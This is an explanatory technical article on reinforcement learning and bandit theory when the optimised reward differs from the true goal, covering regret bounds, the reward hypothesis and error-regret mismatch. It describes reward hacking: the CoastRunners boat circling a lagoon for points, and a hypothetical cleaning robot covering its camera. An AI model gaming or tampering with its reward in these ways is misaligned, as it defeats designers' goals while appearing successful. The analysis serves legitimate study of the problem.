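# The assumption that reward is given, and the theory of corrupted and misspecified reward

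## Rewards, regret and the basic bandit and Markov models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Bandit theory studies the simplest case, a repeated choice among a fixed set of options, and proves bounds on how far a learner's total reward falls short of what the best option would have given. Most results in both fields assume that the reward the learner receives is the quantity that matters. In practice the two can differ, because sensors fail, competitors plant false clicks on adverts, and designers write scoring rules that reward the wrong behaviour. The theory of corrupted and misspecified reward builds on the ordinary models and measures to study what a learner can still achieve when that happens.

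### The multi-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among K options, called arms. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler choosing which of K machines to play next. The game lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round t, the learner picks one arm, aₜ, and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but does not find out what rewards the other arms would have given. If it always plays the arm with the best record so far, it may therefore never discover a better one, but if it keeps trying every arm, it wastes rounds on bad ones. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and receives a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The original motivation was choosing which of several medical treatments to give the next patient.

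In the stochastic bandit, each arm a has a fixed reward distribution with mean μ(a), unknown to the learner, and each pull of the arm gives an independent draw from that distribution. The highest mean is denoted μ*. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is the average reward the learner loses each time it pulls that arm instead of the best one.

The adversarial bandit model does not assume that payoffs come from fixed distributions. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) compares it to a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payoff in each round to any value between 0 and 1. An oblivious adversary ignores the gambler's choices when setting the payoffs, while a non-oblivious one may react to past choices. In either case, the gambler still earns exactly the payoff that the machine shows. The model also applies where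 there is no opponent. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of routing packets through a communication network, where how well each route performs changes in ways that no fixed distribution is likely to capture.

### Regret and pseudo-regret

Total reward is a poor yardstick for a learner, because some problems simply pay more than others. Bandit theory compares the learner with the best single arm instead. If rₜ(a) is the reward that arm a carries in round t, the regret after T rounds is

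R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ).

The first sum is what the best fixed arm would have earned, and the second is what the learner earned. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) describes the difference as the reward lost by not knowing the best arm.

Pseudo-regret moves the maximum outside the expectation:

R̄(T) = maxₐ E[ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ) ].

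Here the comparison is with the arm that is best on average, and not with the arm that happened to come out ahead on one particular run. Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret. In the stochastic bandit it takes a convenient form,

R̄(T) = T·μ* − E[ Σₜ μ(aₜ) ] = Σₐ Δ(a)·E[N(a)],

where N(a) is the number of times the learner pulls arm a. To bound pseudo-regret it is enough to count the pulls of each bad arm. Usage varies between authors, and many papers on stochastic bandits, Slivkins's book among them, just write "regret" for the version in terms of means.

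If two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, and 0 otherwise, the better arm yields 900 on average over 1,000 rounds. A learner that pulls the worse arm 100 times and the better one 900 times has an expected total of 810 + 60 = 870. Its pseudo-regret is therefore 30, which is 100 pulls times the gap of 0.3 between the arms. Regret on a single run also depends on chance. The better arm's total has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so it might have yielded 912 while the learner collected 868, for a regret of 44. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer pseudo-regret in the stochastic case because these fluctuations in general keep expected regret from falling below the order of √T, whereas good algorithms hold pseudo-regret to the order of log T.

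### Three algorithms and their rates

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm gives each arm an optimistic score and pulls the arm with the highest score. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced UCB1, in which the score is the arm's average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / s), where t is the number of rounds so far and s is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the learner pulls the arm more often. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the arms from the example have averaged exactly 0.9 and 0.6 over 900 and 100 pulls. Their scores are about 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 and 0.6 + 0.37 = 0.97, so UCB1 pulls the better arm again. Once a bad arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² pulls, its bonus is at most half the gap, and from then on it can have the highest score only if one of the averages is far from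 its true mean, which is very unlikely. The expected number of pulls of the bad arm is therefore at most 8 ln T / Δ² plus a small constant. Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the regret is of order log T / Δ.

Arm elimination achieves regret of the same order. The learner pulls all the arms in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each average, of width proportional to √(log T / n) after n pulls. When the whole interval of one arm lies below the whole interval of another, the learner drops the lower arm. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, treat the method as an alternative presentation of UCB. The learner pulls an arm with gap Δ about log T / Δ² times before dropping it, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about log T / Δ in total. An arm with a tiny gap adds little regret, even though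 log T / Δ is then large. Slivkins makes this precise by splitting the arms at some threshold ε. Arms with smaller gaps add at most εT to the regret in total, and the others add at most about (K/ε) log T. Choosing ε to balance the two gives a bound of order √(KT log T) whatever the gaps are.

Neither method is safe in the rigged casino. An adversary that can predict the next pull can make that arm pay nothing, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that it can force a regret of at least T/2 on any deterministic learner. Exp3, the algorithm of Auer and his co-authors for the adversarial bandit, therefore chooses at random. It keeps a weight for each arm and picks arms with probability roughly proportional to weight, but spreads a small share of the probability evenly so that it keeps trying every arm. After each round it divides the reward it received by the probability of choosing that arm, and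 records zero for all the other arms. If an arm with probability 0.2 pays 0.5, Exp3 records 2.5, and since it picks that arm one time in five, the average record is the true reward of 0.5. An arm's weight grows exponentially with its estimated total reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the original analysis bounds expected regret by 2.63 √(TK ln K) against any fixed assignment of rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of √(2TK ln K), which also grows as √T, for the pseudo-regret of a slightly different version.

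### Lower bounds and sublinear regret

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can do better than a certain rate. Lai and Robbins proved the classic one for stochastic bandits in 1985. It applies to any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem, meaning that its pulls of bad arms grow more slowly than any power of T. For rewards of 0 or 1, such an algorithm must in the long run pull a bad arm at least ln T / kl(μ, μ*) times. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with those means, which measures how easily the two can be told apart from data. The limit exists because a learner must sample the worse arm often enough to rule out that it is the better one. For means of 0.6 and 0.9 the divergence is about 0.31, so at T = 100,000 the formula gives about 37 pulls and a regret of about 11.

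A second lower bound concerns the worst case. For any algorithm and any horizon there is a stochastic bandit on which the pseudo-regret is at least √(KT)/20. The proof gives every arm a mean of 1/2 except one, whose mean is higher by about √(K/T). Some arm gets at most T/K pulls, too few to reveal so small a difference, and failing to play the better arm for most of the game gives a regret of about T × √(K/T) = √(KT). Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, call this "a prototypical hard instance". The bound is consistent with the logarithmic rates because the gap here shrinks as T grows, while Lai and Robbins keep the arms fixed.

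The table below applies the formulas to the two arms with means 0.9 and 0.6. The second column gives the expected regret from picking an arm at random each time. The last two give upper bounds on regret, from the UCB1 theorem and from the √(2TK ln K) bound for Exp3.

| Rounds T | Random choice | UCB1 bound | Exp3 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 | 185 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 247 | 167 |
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 308 | 527 |
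| 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 370 | 1,665 |

At 1,000 rounds the UCB1 bound is worse than the loss from tossing a coin, because its constants are loose. The important property is how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Random choice loses 0.15 per round on average, so its regret is linear in T. Regret is also linear, though it grows more slowly, for a learner that plays the arm that currently looks best but spends a fixed 10 per cent of rounds on random trials. Half of those trials land on the worse arm, so the learner keeps losing at least 0.015 per round on average. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and the average regret per round then tends to zero. A learner with sublinear regret is called a no-regret learner.

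Sublinear regret became the standard of success because it separates learners that eventually match the best arm from those that never do, and because lower bounds rule out anything much stronger. A learner that starts out ignorant cannot avoid regret entirely, but it can keep regret sublinear even when an adversary sets the payoffs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call sublinear regret "the main goal" in that setting, and Exp3 achieves it, with an average payoff that approaches the best arm's at a rate of 1/√T.

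### Markov decision processes

In a stochastic bandit, pulling an arm does not affect the rewards available later. In most tasks, actions change the agent's later situation, as when a boat turns left and ends up somewhere else. The standard model for such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for that step. The transition probabilities and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. This is the Markov property. A bandit with fixed reward distributions is an MDP with a single state.

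The last symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Discounting makes it possible to compare policies in tasks that never end. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step and another earns 2. The second is better, but as MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out, both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the policies. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the two policies are worth 10 and 20.

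A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) measures a policy's performance by its expected cumulative reward, with or without discounting. A discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Regret is again the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the learner.

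### True and observed reward

All these formulas contain a single reward, r. To study what happens when it is wrong, we need to distinguish the true reward r*, which the designer wants maximised, from the observed reward r̂, which the learner receives. The learner may never see r*. (The star in r* marks the true value, not a maximum as in μ*.)

The usual illustration is a boat race described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of the game. Most people would take that aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets,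 timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) presents the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Here the extra rewards changed which policy was best.

In this example r̂ is the points, and r* might be the boat's final position or its finishing time, depending on what the designers wanted. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, sketch the two as equal on most trajectories but very different in the lagoon, where r̂ is high and r* is zero. They add that the agent lost every race. Ordinary noise would have averaged out over many laps, but every further lap in the lagoon gave the same high score,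 and the agent's regret measured in points was small.

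## What it means to take the reward as given

The boat in the lagoon did well by the measure used to compute regret and badly by the one its designers cared about. Treating these two measures as the same relies on several assumptions. It assumes that a single number can express the goal, that the observed reward is an unbiased sample of the reward counted in regret, and that the learner cannot change how the reward is produced or how it reaches the learner. It also assumes that the learner receives a reward every round without having to give anything up for it. Many proofs further assume that the learner knows the reward function from the start. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

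### Whether a number can express the goal

The reward hypothesis is the claim that a number can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces it to Richard Sutton in 2004. In his words, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is one number, as opposed to separate scores for, say, speed and safety. More exactly, the hypothesis is that for any goal there is a reward function r such that one policy serves the goal better than another whenever its expected total of r is higher.

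This is a claim that a suitable reward function exists, not that anyone has written it down. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes sequential decision making as relying in practice on the user to define the reward. The boat race is therefore not a counterexample. Points were the wrong reward for a race, but a reward for finishing early would have expressed the aim well enough.

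Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is one particular deterministic policy π, the hypothesis holds trivially. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action π(s) and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write that function already knows what the agent should do in every state, and doesn't need a learner to find out.

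The same paper then takes goals to be preferences between possible courses of events. It starts from the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, under which a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising an expected utility. For sequences of events these axioms do not guarantee that utility is a plain sum of rewards. Even when preferences have the Markov property, a second signal may be necessary, a multiplier m that rescales everything that comes later:

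utility of a sequence = r(first step) + m(first step) × utility of the rest.

The multiplier lets current events change how much later ones matter. A plain sum is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an additivity axiom. According to the paper, inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour may give poor results if that person's preferences violate these axioms.

Some goals do not rank all outcomes. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, as someone might think of a gain in privacy and a gain in safety. Totals of reward are real numbers, so for any two totals, either one is larger or they are equal. A reward function can therefore encode only goals for which all outcomes are comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions partly because of this limit.

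In 2021, Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved a different kind of limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider a designer who must convey a task to a learner through a Markov reward function, which cannot depend on earlier history. The designer may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A ranking can place walking into a fire below standing still, while "reach the goal as fast as possible" only picks out the best behaviour. For each kind of description, they show that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

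A small example shows why. A robot passes through two rooms, once each, and in each room it either locks the door or leaves it open. The state records only which room the robot is in. Let x₁ and x₀ be the rewards for locking and not locking in the first room, and y₁ and y₀ the same for the second. The four possible policies earn

- x₁ + y₁ for locking both doors,
- x₁ + y₀ for locking only the first,
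- x₀ + y₁ for locking only the second,
- x₀ + y₀ for locking neither.

The totals for locking both doors and locking neither add up to the same number as the totals for the two policies that lock one door. Suppose Alice accepts any policy that locks at least one door and wants all three such policies to be optimal. They must then earn the same total, V, so locking neither door also earns V, and the one bad policy is optimal too. Abel and colleagues use an example with this structure, with two states, two actions and three acceptable policies out of four. They also consider a weaker demand, under which acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every bad one. A reward of 1 for each locked door meets this demand, with totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

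The weaker demand does not always help. If the task is to lock exactly one door, both acceptable totals would have to exceed both unacceptable ones, which is impossible when the two pairs have the same sum. Alice could solve this by recording in the state what the robot did in the first room, so the limit depends on how she describes the state as well as on the goal. Abel and colleagues still use only Markov rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that a reward defined on histories is hard to learn. Their result also assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and a discount factor that Alice cannot choose. Under these assumptions, they give efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward function exists and construct one if it does.

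If no reward function expresses the goal, r* does not exist and true regret is undefined. The theory of corrupted reward mostly does not address this problem. It assumes that r* exists and describes what happens when the learner receives a different reward.

### Whether the observed reward is an unbiased sample

For a bandit, the claim that the observed reward is unbiased reads

E[ r̂ₜ | the past, aₜ = a ] = μ(a),

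where μ(a) is arm a's mean true reward, the quantity in the formula for pseudo-regret. For an MDP, r*(s, a) takes the place of μ(a).

Papers on regret seldom state this as an assumption, because they use one symbol for both the mean of the observed rewards and the mean that defines regret. In the UCB1 paper, Auer and colleagues describe the rewards of arm i as "independent and identically distributed according to an unknown law with unknown expectation µi", and a few lines later they define regret using the same µi. They note that their proofs work without independence as long as the expected value of each reward from arm i, given that arm's earlier rewards, is µi. UCB1 can therefore handle some dependence between rounds and any dependence between arms.

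The proof uses the condition at one step. A standard inequality on averages shows that after s pulls an arm's average reward exceeds its mean by more than the bonus √(2 ln t / s) with probability at most 1/t⁴, and the same bound applies to falling short by more than the bonus. If the observed rewards had mean μ(a) + b instead, the inequality would hold around μ(a) + b, and more pulls would make the learner more certain of the wrong mean.

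The standard regret analysis for MDPs has the same form. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) considers a learner that takes action a in state s and receives a random reward with mean r̄(s, a). It defines regret after T steps as Tρ* minus the sum of the rewards received, where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward any policy can achieve. Since ρ* is computed from r̄, the benchmark and the learner's total are based on the same reward function.

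This is the claim that fails in the lagoon. The boat received points on every lap without giving anything up for them, and it never tampered with the score. But the points were not an unbiased sample of anything a race is meant to reward.

### Where the reward comes from

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward at each step. The agent can influence which reward it gets by moving to a different state, but it cannot change the rule that turns states and actions into rewards. Formally, the distribution of r̂ₜ given the current state and action does not depend on what the agent did earlier.

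Regret bounds can fail when rewards depend on what the learner has done. Jaksch and colleagues discuss MDPs whose rewards change at every step. If the changes do not depend on the learner's actions, a learner that knows the transition probabilities can keep its regret to the order of √T, but an opponent who chooses the rewards in response to the learner's history may "inflict linear loss on the learner". Rewards can also depend on the learner's behavior when there is no opponent. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by MacGlashan and co-authors that when people reward an agent by hand, the reward tends to depend on the agent's whole policy and not just on its current state.

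Interference with the reward can also go unnoticed because it fits within the formalism. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that detects dust, and the robot can cover the lens. If the state includes whether the lens is covered, the reward is again a fixed function of state and action, and every theorem about MDPs applies. But the policy with the highest observed reward may now be to cover the camera, and regret is measured relative to that policy.

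Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, has objected, with good reason, to the way textbooks treat reward as part of the environment. Events happen in a kitchen or on a road, and a person or mechanism has to judge whether they are good. In most applications, the reward is the output of a program that somebody wrote, but placing the judge in the environment makes the reward look like a fact about the world that the agent discovers.

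"Environment" is a technical term here. The standard textbook on reinforcement learning treats anything the agent cannot control absolutely as part of its environment, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment even though they are inside its casing. So do the rewards that an animal's brain computes. On this definition the reward has to be external, because an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left. The agent may still know a great deal about how its reward is computed.

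This answers the objection as a matter of terminology, but it also shows how much the convention assumes. The textbook defines the reward as beyond the agent's control, but a particular robot may still be able to reach its own camera, depending on how it is built. A scoring program can also be wrong even when the agent has no control over it. The textbook does warn designers that the rewards they set up must truly indicate what they want, giving the example of a chess program that is rewarded for captures and learns to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. But it leaves this problem to the designer, and the algorithms it goes on to present use whatever reward they receive.

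Researchers have also built agents that generate rewards internally. Barto, Singh and Lewis date this work to the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced methods for imitating curiosity within reinforcement learning. These agents compute the reward themselves, but this leaves open who chose the criteria for it.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, answered that question in terms of evolution. They assume a fitness function, which evaluates an agent's life as a whole, and a range of environments the agent might face. The best reward function is the one that leads a learning agent to the highest average fitness across those environments. In their experiments, an automated search found such functions, and agents could reach higher fitness with them than with rewards based on fitness alone. Fitness corresponds to r* here and the reward to r̂, and the two differ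 on purpose.

A difference between r̂ and r* is therefore not always a fault. A reward can define the task, but in reward shaping it gives the agent hints that guide it towards completing the task, which Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs". The targets in CoastRunners were hints of this kind, but the agent could keep collecting them by going in a circle.

### Rewards that cost nothing, and rewards known in advance

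Kory Mathewson of Google DeepMind says most reinforcement learning research assumes "a meaningful reward signal that is available to an agent at every moment". In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) adds that this signal usually comes from a hand-programmed function, and argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone must first write such a function for every new environment.

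This availability is built into the algorithms. Exp3 draws an arm and, in the next line, receives its reward. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, takes an action, obtains a reward and observes the next state. The bandit learner always sees the reward of the arm it chose, and the regret formula has no penalty for observing it. This is restrictive when measuring a reward requires a laboratory test or an hour of an expert's time, and some models drop the assumption by letting the reward go unobserved or penalizing the learner for observing it.

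Many papers on MDPs go further and give the learner the reward function in advance. They often treat episodic problems, in which the task restarts after every H steps. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) assumes that rewards are deterministic and known, so the learner has to learn only the transition probabilities. Its algorithm, UCBVI, stores the states it has visited and the actions it has taken, but no rewards. To estimate the value of an action, it adds the known reward, an estimate of the value of what follows, and a bonus for uncertainty. Over enough steps, its regret matches the lower bound of order √(HSAT) up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are here the numbers of states and actions. Such a learner never observes a reward in any meaningful sense, so the accuracy of its reward observations is not in question.

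*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different model. The reward is a deterministic function of the step, state and action, and the agent receives it as it acts. A single visit to a state and action at a given step therefore reveals the reward exactly. According to a footnote, "our results generalize to randomized reward functions".

| Algorithm | What the learner knows about rewards at the start | How rewards arise | What regret counts |
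|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | their range | random draws with a fixed mean for each arm | the same means |
| Exp3 | their range | any sequence, fixed in advance | the same sequence |
| UCRL2 | their range | random draws with a fixed mean for each state and action | the rewards received |
| UCBVI | the whole function | a deterministic function | the same function |
| Q-learning with confidence bonuses | their range | a deterministic function, revealed on each visit | the same function |

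Azar and colleagues assume that the rewards are known, but say that "extending our algorithm to unknown stochastic rewards poses no real difficulty". The analysis of UCRL2, which starts without knowing the rewards, supports this. After N visits to a state and action, its uncertainty is about √(3.5 L/N) for the mean reward, where L is a logarithmic factor, and about √(14 S L/N) for the transition probabilities, because there are S of them to estimate, one for each state. Errors about transitions can also do more harm, because they can leave the learner in a bad part of the MDP, and getting out may take up to D steps on average. D is the diameter, the average number of steps the fastest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. In the final bound, the transitions contribute roughly D√S times as much regret as the rewards, which is 200 times as much with 100 states and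 a diameter of 20.

Learning an unknown reward function therefore takes few samples compared with learning the environment's transitions. But the calculation holds only if the observed rewards are unbiased, so that their average over N visits converges to the true value. The extension Azar and colleagues have in mind covers a learner that does not yet know r*, but not one that receives samples of some other quantity.

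### Noise, adversaries and the two senses of "misspecified"

Random noise does not violate these claims if its mean is zero for every arm. If a sensor adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability, the observed reward is still an unbiased sample, and the learner only needs more pulls to average out the noise.

Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and a faulty counter misses one click in ten at random. The observed means are then 0.81 and 0.54. By the definition above, this reward is corrupted, since neither mean is right, but not misspecified, because the better headline still has the higher mean. If the counter instead misses four in ten of the clicks on the better headline and none on the other, the observed means are 0.54 and 0.6. This reverses the ranking, so a no-regret learner will settle on the worse headline. The fault is random from click to click in both cases,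 but the outcome depends on the average error for each arm and how it differs between arms.

Adversarial bandits drop the assumption of fixed reward distributions but still assume that the observed reward is the true one. In the Exp3 paper, Auer and colleagues compare what the gambler earned with what another sequence of pulls would have earned, where "both returns are determined by the initial assignment of rewards". The learner receives the reward that the adversary assigns, and regret is calculated from that same reward. Observed and true reward therefore match more closely than in the stochastic bandit, where an observation is only a noisy sample. If a competitor plants false clicks on an advert, Exp3's guarantee applies to the total number of clicks, including the false ones, and gives the advertiser no guarantee about the number of customers.

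The word "misspecified" causes more confusion, because in bandit theory it usually describes the learner's model of the rewards rather than the goal. The term is used in contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information, called the context, before each choice, such as the age of the reader about to see a headline. The learner has a class of candidate functions that predict reward from context and action, and picks the one that fits its data best. Most analyses assume realizability, which means that the class contains the true function for the average reward. If it doesn't, the class is misspecified.

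Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, treat "model misspecification" and "reward corruption" as separate problems, with a variant of their algorithm for each. Their term "ground truth reward function" can mislead readers, because it means the expected value of the reward that the learner receives, given the context and the action. In the basic setting, then, even the "true" function in this literature is an average of observed reward.

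Suppose a news site predicts clicks with a straight line in the reader's age, while the real click rate peaks at 40 and falls on either side. The model class is misspecified, and the site will choose some headlines badly, but it still chooses them to get clicks, and its regret is still measured in clicks. Adding curved functions to the class solves the problem. If the site's owners want subscriptions, and sensational headlines attract clicks but drive subscribers away, the reward itself is misspecified. Curved functions would then help the site predict clicks more accurately, and so choose more of the headlines that drive subscribers away.

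## How much is lost when the reward being optimised is wrong

A news site that chooses headlines to maximise clicks when its owners want subscriptions can lose in two ways. It may fail to find the headline that gets the most clicks, and that headline may bring in few subscriptions. In a bandit problem, a short calculation separates the two losses.

### From observed regret to true regret

Let μ(a) be the mean true reward of arm a, and μ̂(a) the mean of the rewards the learner observes when it pulls a. The error of the arm is e(a) = μ̂(a) − μ(a), which is positive when the observed reward is too high. Let a* be the arm with the highest true mean. In round t the learner gives up μ(a*) − μ(aₜ) of true reward, and since μ(a) = μ̂(a) − e(a),

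μ(a*) − μ(aₜ) = [μ̂(a*) − μ̂(aₜ)] + [e(aₜ) − e(a*)].

Summed over all rounds, the first bracket is the learner's shortfall against a* in observed reward. Observed regret is the shortfall against whichever arm has the highest observed mean, so it is at least as large. Therefore

true regret ≤ observed regret + Σₜ [e(aₜ) − e(a*)].

The theorems about UCB1 and Exp3 bound only the first term on the right. The second term grows in proportion to T if the learner settles on an arm whose error is larger than that of a*. An error that is the same for every arm cancels out, so the harm comes from overrating the arm the learner ends up playing or underrating the best one.

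Suppose arm A has an observed mean of 0.9 and a true mean of 0.1, while arm B's observed and true means are both 0.6. The observed gap is 0.3, so over 10,000 rounds the UCB1 theorem bounds the expected number of pulls of B by 8 ln T / 0.09 + 4.3 ≈ 823. The learner therefore pulls A at least 9,177 times on average and loses 0.5 of true reward each time, so its expected true regret is at least about 4,590, compared with 2,500 for choosing an arm at random.

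| Rounds T | Pulls of B under UCB1, at most | True regret of UCB1, at least | True regret of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 618 | 191 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 823 | 4,589 | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 1,028 | 49,486 | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,232 | 499,384 | 250,000 |

A learner that pulls B n times has an observed regret of 0.3n and a true regret of 0.5(T − n), so in this example lowering observed regret always raises true regret. At 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 247 + 0.8 × 9,177 ≈ 7,589. This exceeds the true regret by 3,000 because A's observed mean is 0.3 higher than B's in each of the 10,000 rounds.

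However, a learner can't use this calculation to find out that the reward is wrong, because e(a) depends on the true means, which the learner never observes. To get a guarantee, the designer has to assume something about the size of the errors.

### A small error everywhere

The simplest assumption is that no arm's error exceeds some ε in either direction. Then e(aₜ) − e(a*) is at most 2ε, and true regret is at most observed regret plus 2εT. The factor of 2 is necessary. If two arms look almost equally good, but the one that looks slightly better is overrated by ε and the other underrated by ε, the learner loses nearly 2ε in every round. Even ε = 0.01 can add up to 200 to the loss over 10,000 rounds, close to the UCB1 theorem's bound of 247 on the loss from learning.

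The same argument works in a discounted MDP. Suppose r̂(s, a) is within ε of r*(s, a) for every state and action. The total values that the two rewards assign to any policy then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Let π̂ be the best policy under r̂ and π* the best under r*. The observed value of π* is at most ε/(1 − γ) below its true value. The observed value of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*, and the true value of π̂ is at most ε/(1 − γ) below its observed value. The true value of π̂ is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of π*. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2, compared with a total of 100 for a policy that earns 1 at every step.

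This bound helps when a sensor is slightly off everywhere. It depends on the largest error anywhere, so a single bad place, such as the lagoon in the boat race, makes it useless. In the example with arms A and B, ε is 0.8, so the bound permits a loss of 1.6 per round, even though rewards only range from 0 to 1.

An error that is small relative to the largest reward can also determine what the agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a common state worth 0, an instrumental state worth −1, which is useful only as a means, and a terminal goal worth a large number M. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in the common state, so its average reward from pursuing the goal is low. If the proxy gives the instrumental state a reward of M/20, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever, collecting a true reward of −1 at every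 step. For M = 1,000, the proxy is wrong by 51 in that state, about 5 per cent of the largest reward.

A limit on the corruption level C, the total corruption over all rounds, allows large errors as long as they are rare. The boat met the same error on every lap, so its total corruption kept growing.

### A small error on average

Designers cannot compare r̂ with r* in every state, least of all in states nobody has visited. They can measure the error on a sample, such as a set of answers people have rated, and they usually train reward models to minimise the average error on such a sample. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a kind that the model overrates by 1, and the model is exact on the rest. Its mean squared error is only 0.001. But if the overrating gives that kind of answer the highest score, a policy that maximises the score will always choose it, and can lose up to 1 each time.

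Low training error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Lukas Fluri and co-authors, calls this an error-regret mismatch. The paper measures regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, so a regret of 1 means that optimisation has produced the worst policy available.

Average error on the data limits the loss if the data cover what the policy will do. Let v be the mean squared error on the data, and suppose a policy takes no action more than κ times as often as it appears in the data. The mean squared error under that policy is then at most κv, and the average error is at most √(κv). If this holds for both the learned policy and the best one, the loss is at most 2√(κv). In the example above, κ is 1,000 and v is 0.001, so the bound is 2, which is too large to be informative.

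No learner can do fundamentally better in the worst case, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, proved for contextual bandits. Their learner receives a fixed log of N rewards between 0 and 1, and a class F of candidate reward functions whose best member has a mean squared error of v. It may output any policy it likes. For every learner there is a true reward on which its expected loss per decision is at least

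(1/48) · [ √(κv) + √(κ log₂|F| / N) ].

Only the second term shrinks as the log grows. The proof places the error where data are thin. In half of all cases the learner faces a context with two actions, one of which appears in the log only once in κ times. Every function in F rates the two actions equally, but the rare one is actually slightly better or slightly worse, independently in each context. With κ = 10, v = 0.001 and a million logged rewards, the construction uses 43,000 such contexts. Each rare action has a mean reward of either 0.64 or 0.36, and the log holds only about one reward for it, a 0 or a 1. One such reward is too little to tell which mean is correct, so the learner loses at least 0.018 per decision on average.

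The number of contexts in this construction grows with N, so the theorem does not show that more data never help. In a fixed environment, a learner not confined to F could eventually learn which actions are better. The largest single error in the construction is also √(2κv), or 0.14 here, so the loss is no greater than one would expect from the uniform bound. The result concerns a misspecified model class, because the logged rewards are unbiased samples of r*, and biased rewards could cause a greater loss.

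Only differences between errors matter, so a learner can sometimes remove an error by fitting differences between rewards. Lee and colleagues consider rewards distorted by an amount that depends on the context but is the same for every action, as when some raters score everything generously. Fitting the difference between two actions' rewards in the same context cancels the distortion. For a finite class of functions, this removes the misspecification term from their error bound. With linear models, it can increase the variance of the estimates, so it is not always worthwhile.

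### What a language model loses by aligning to a proxy

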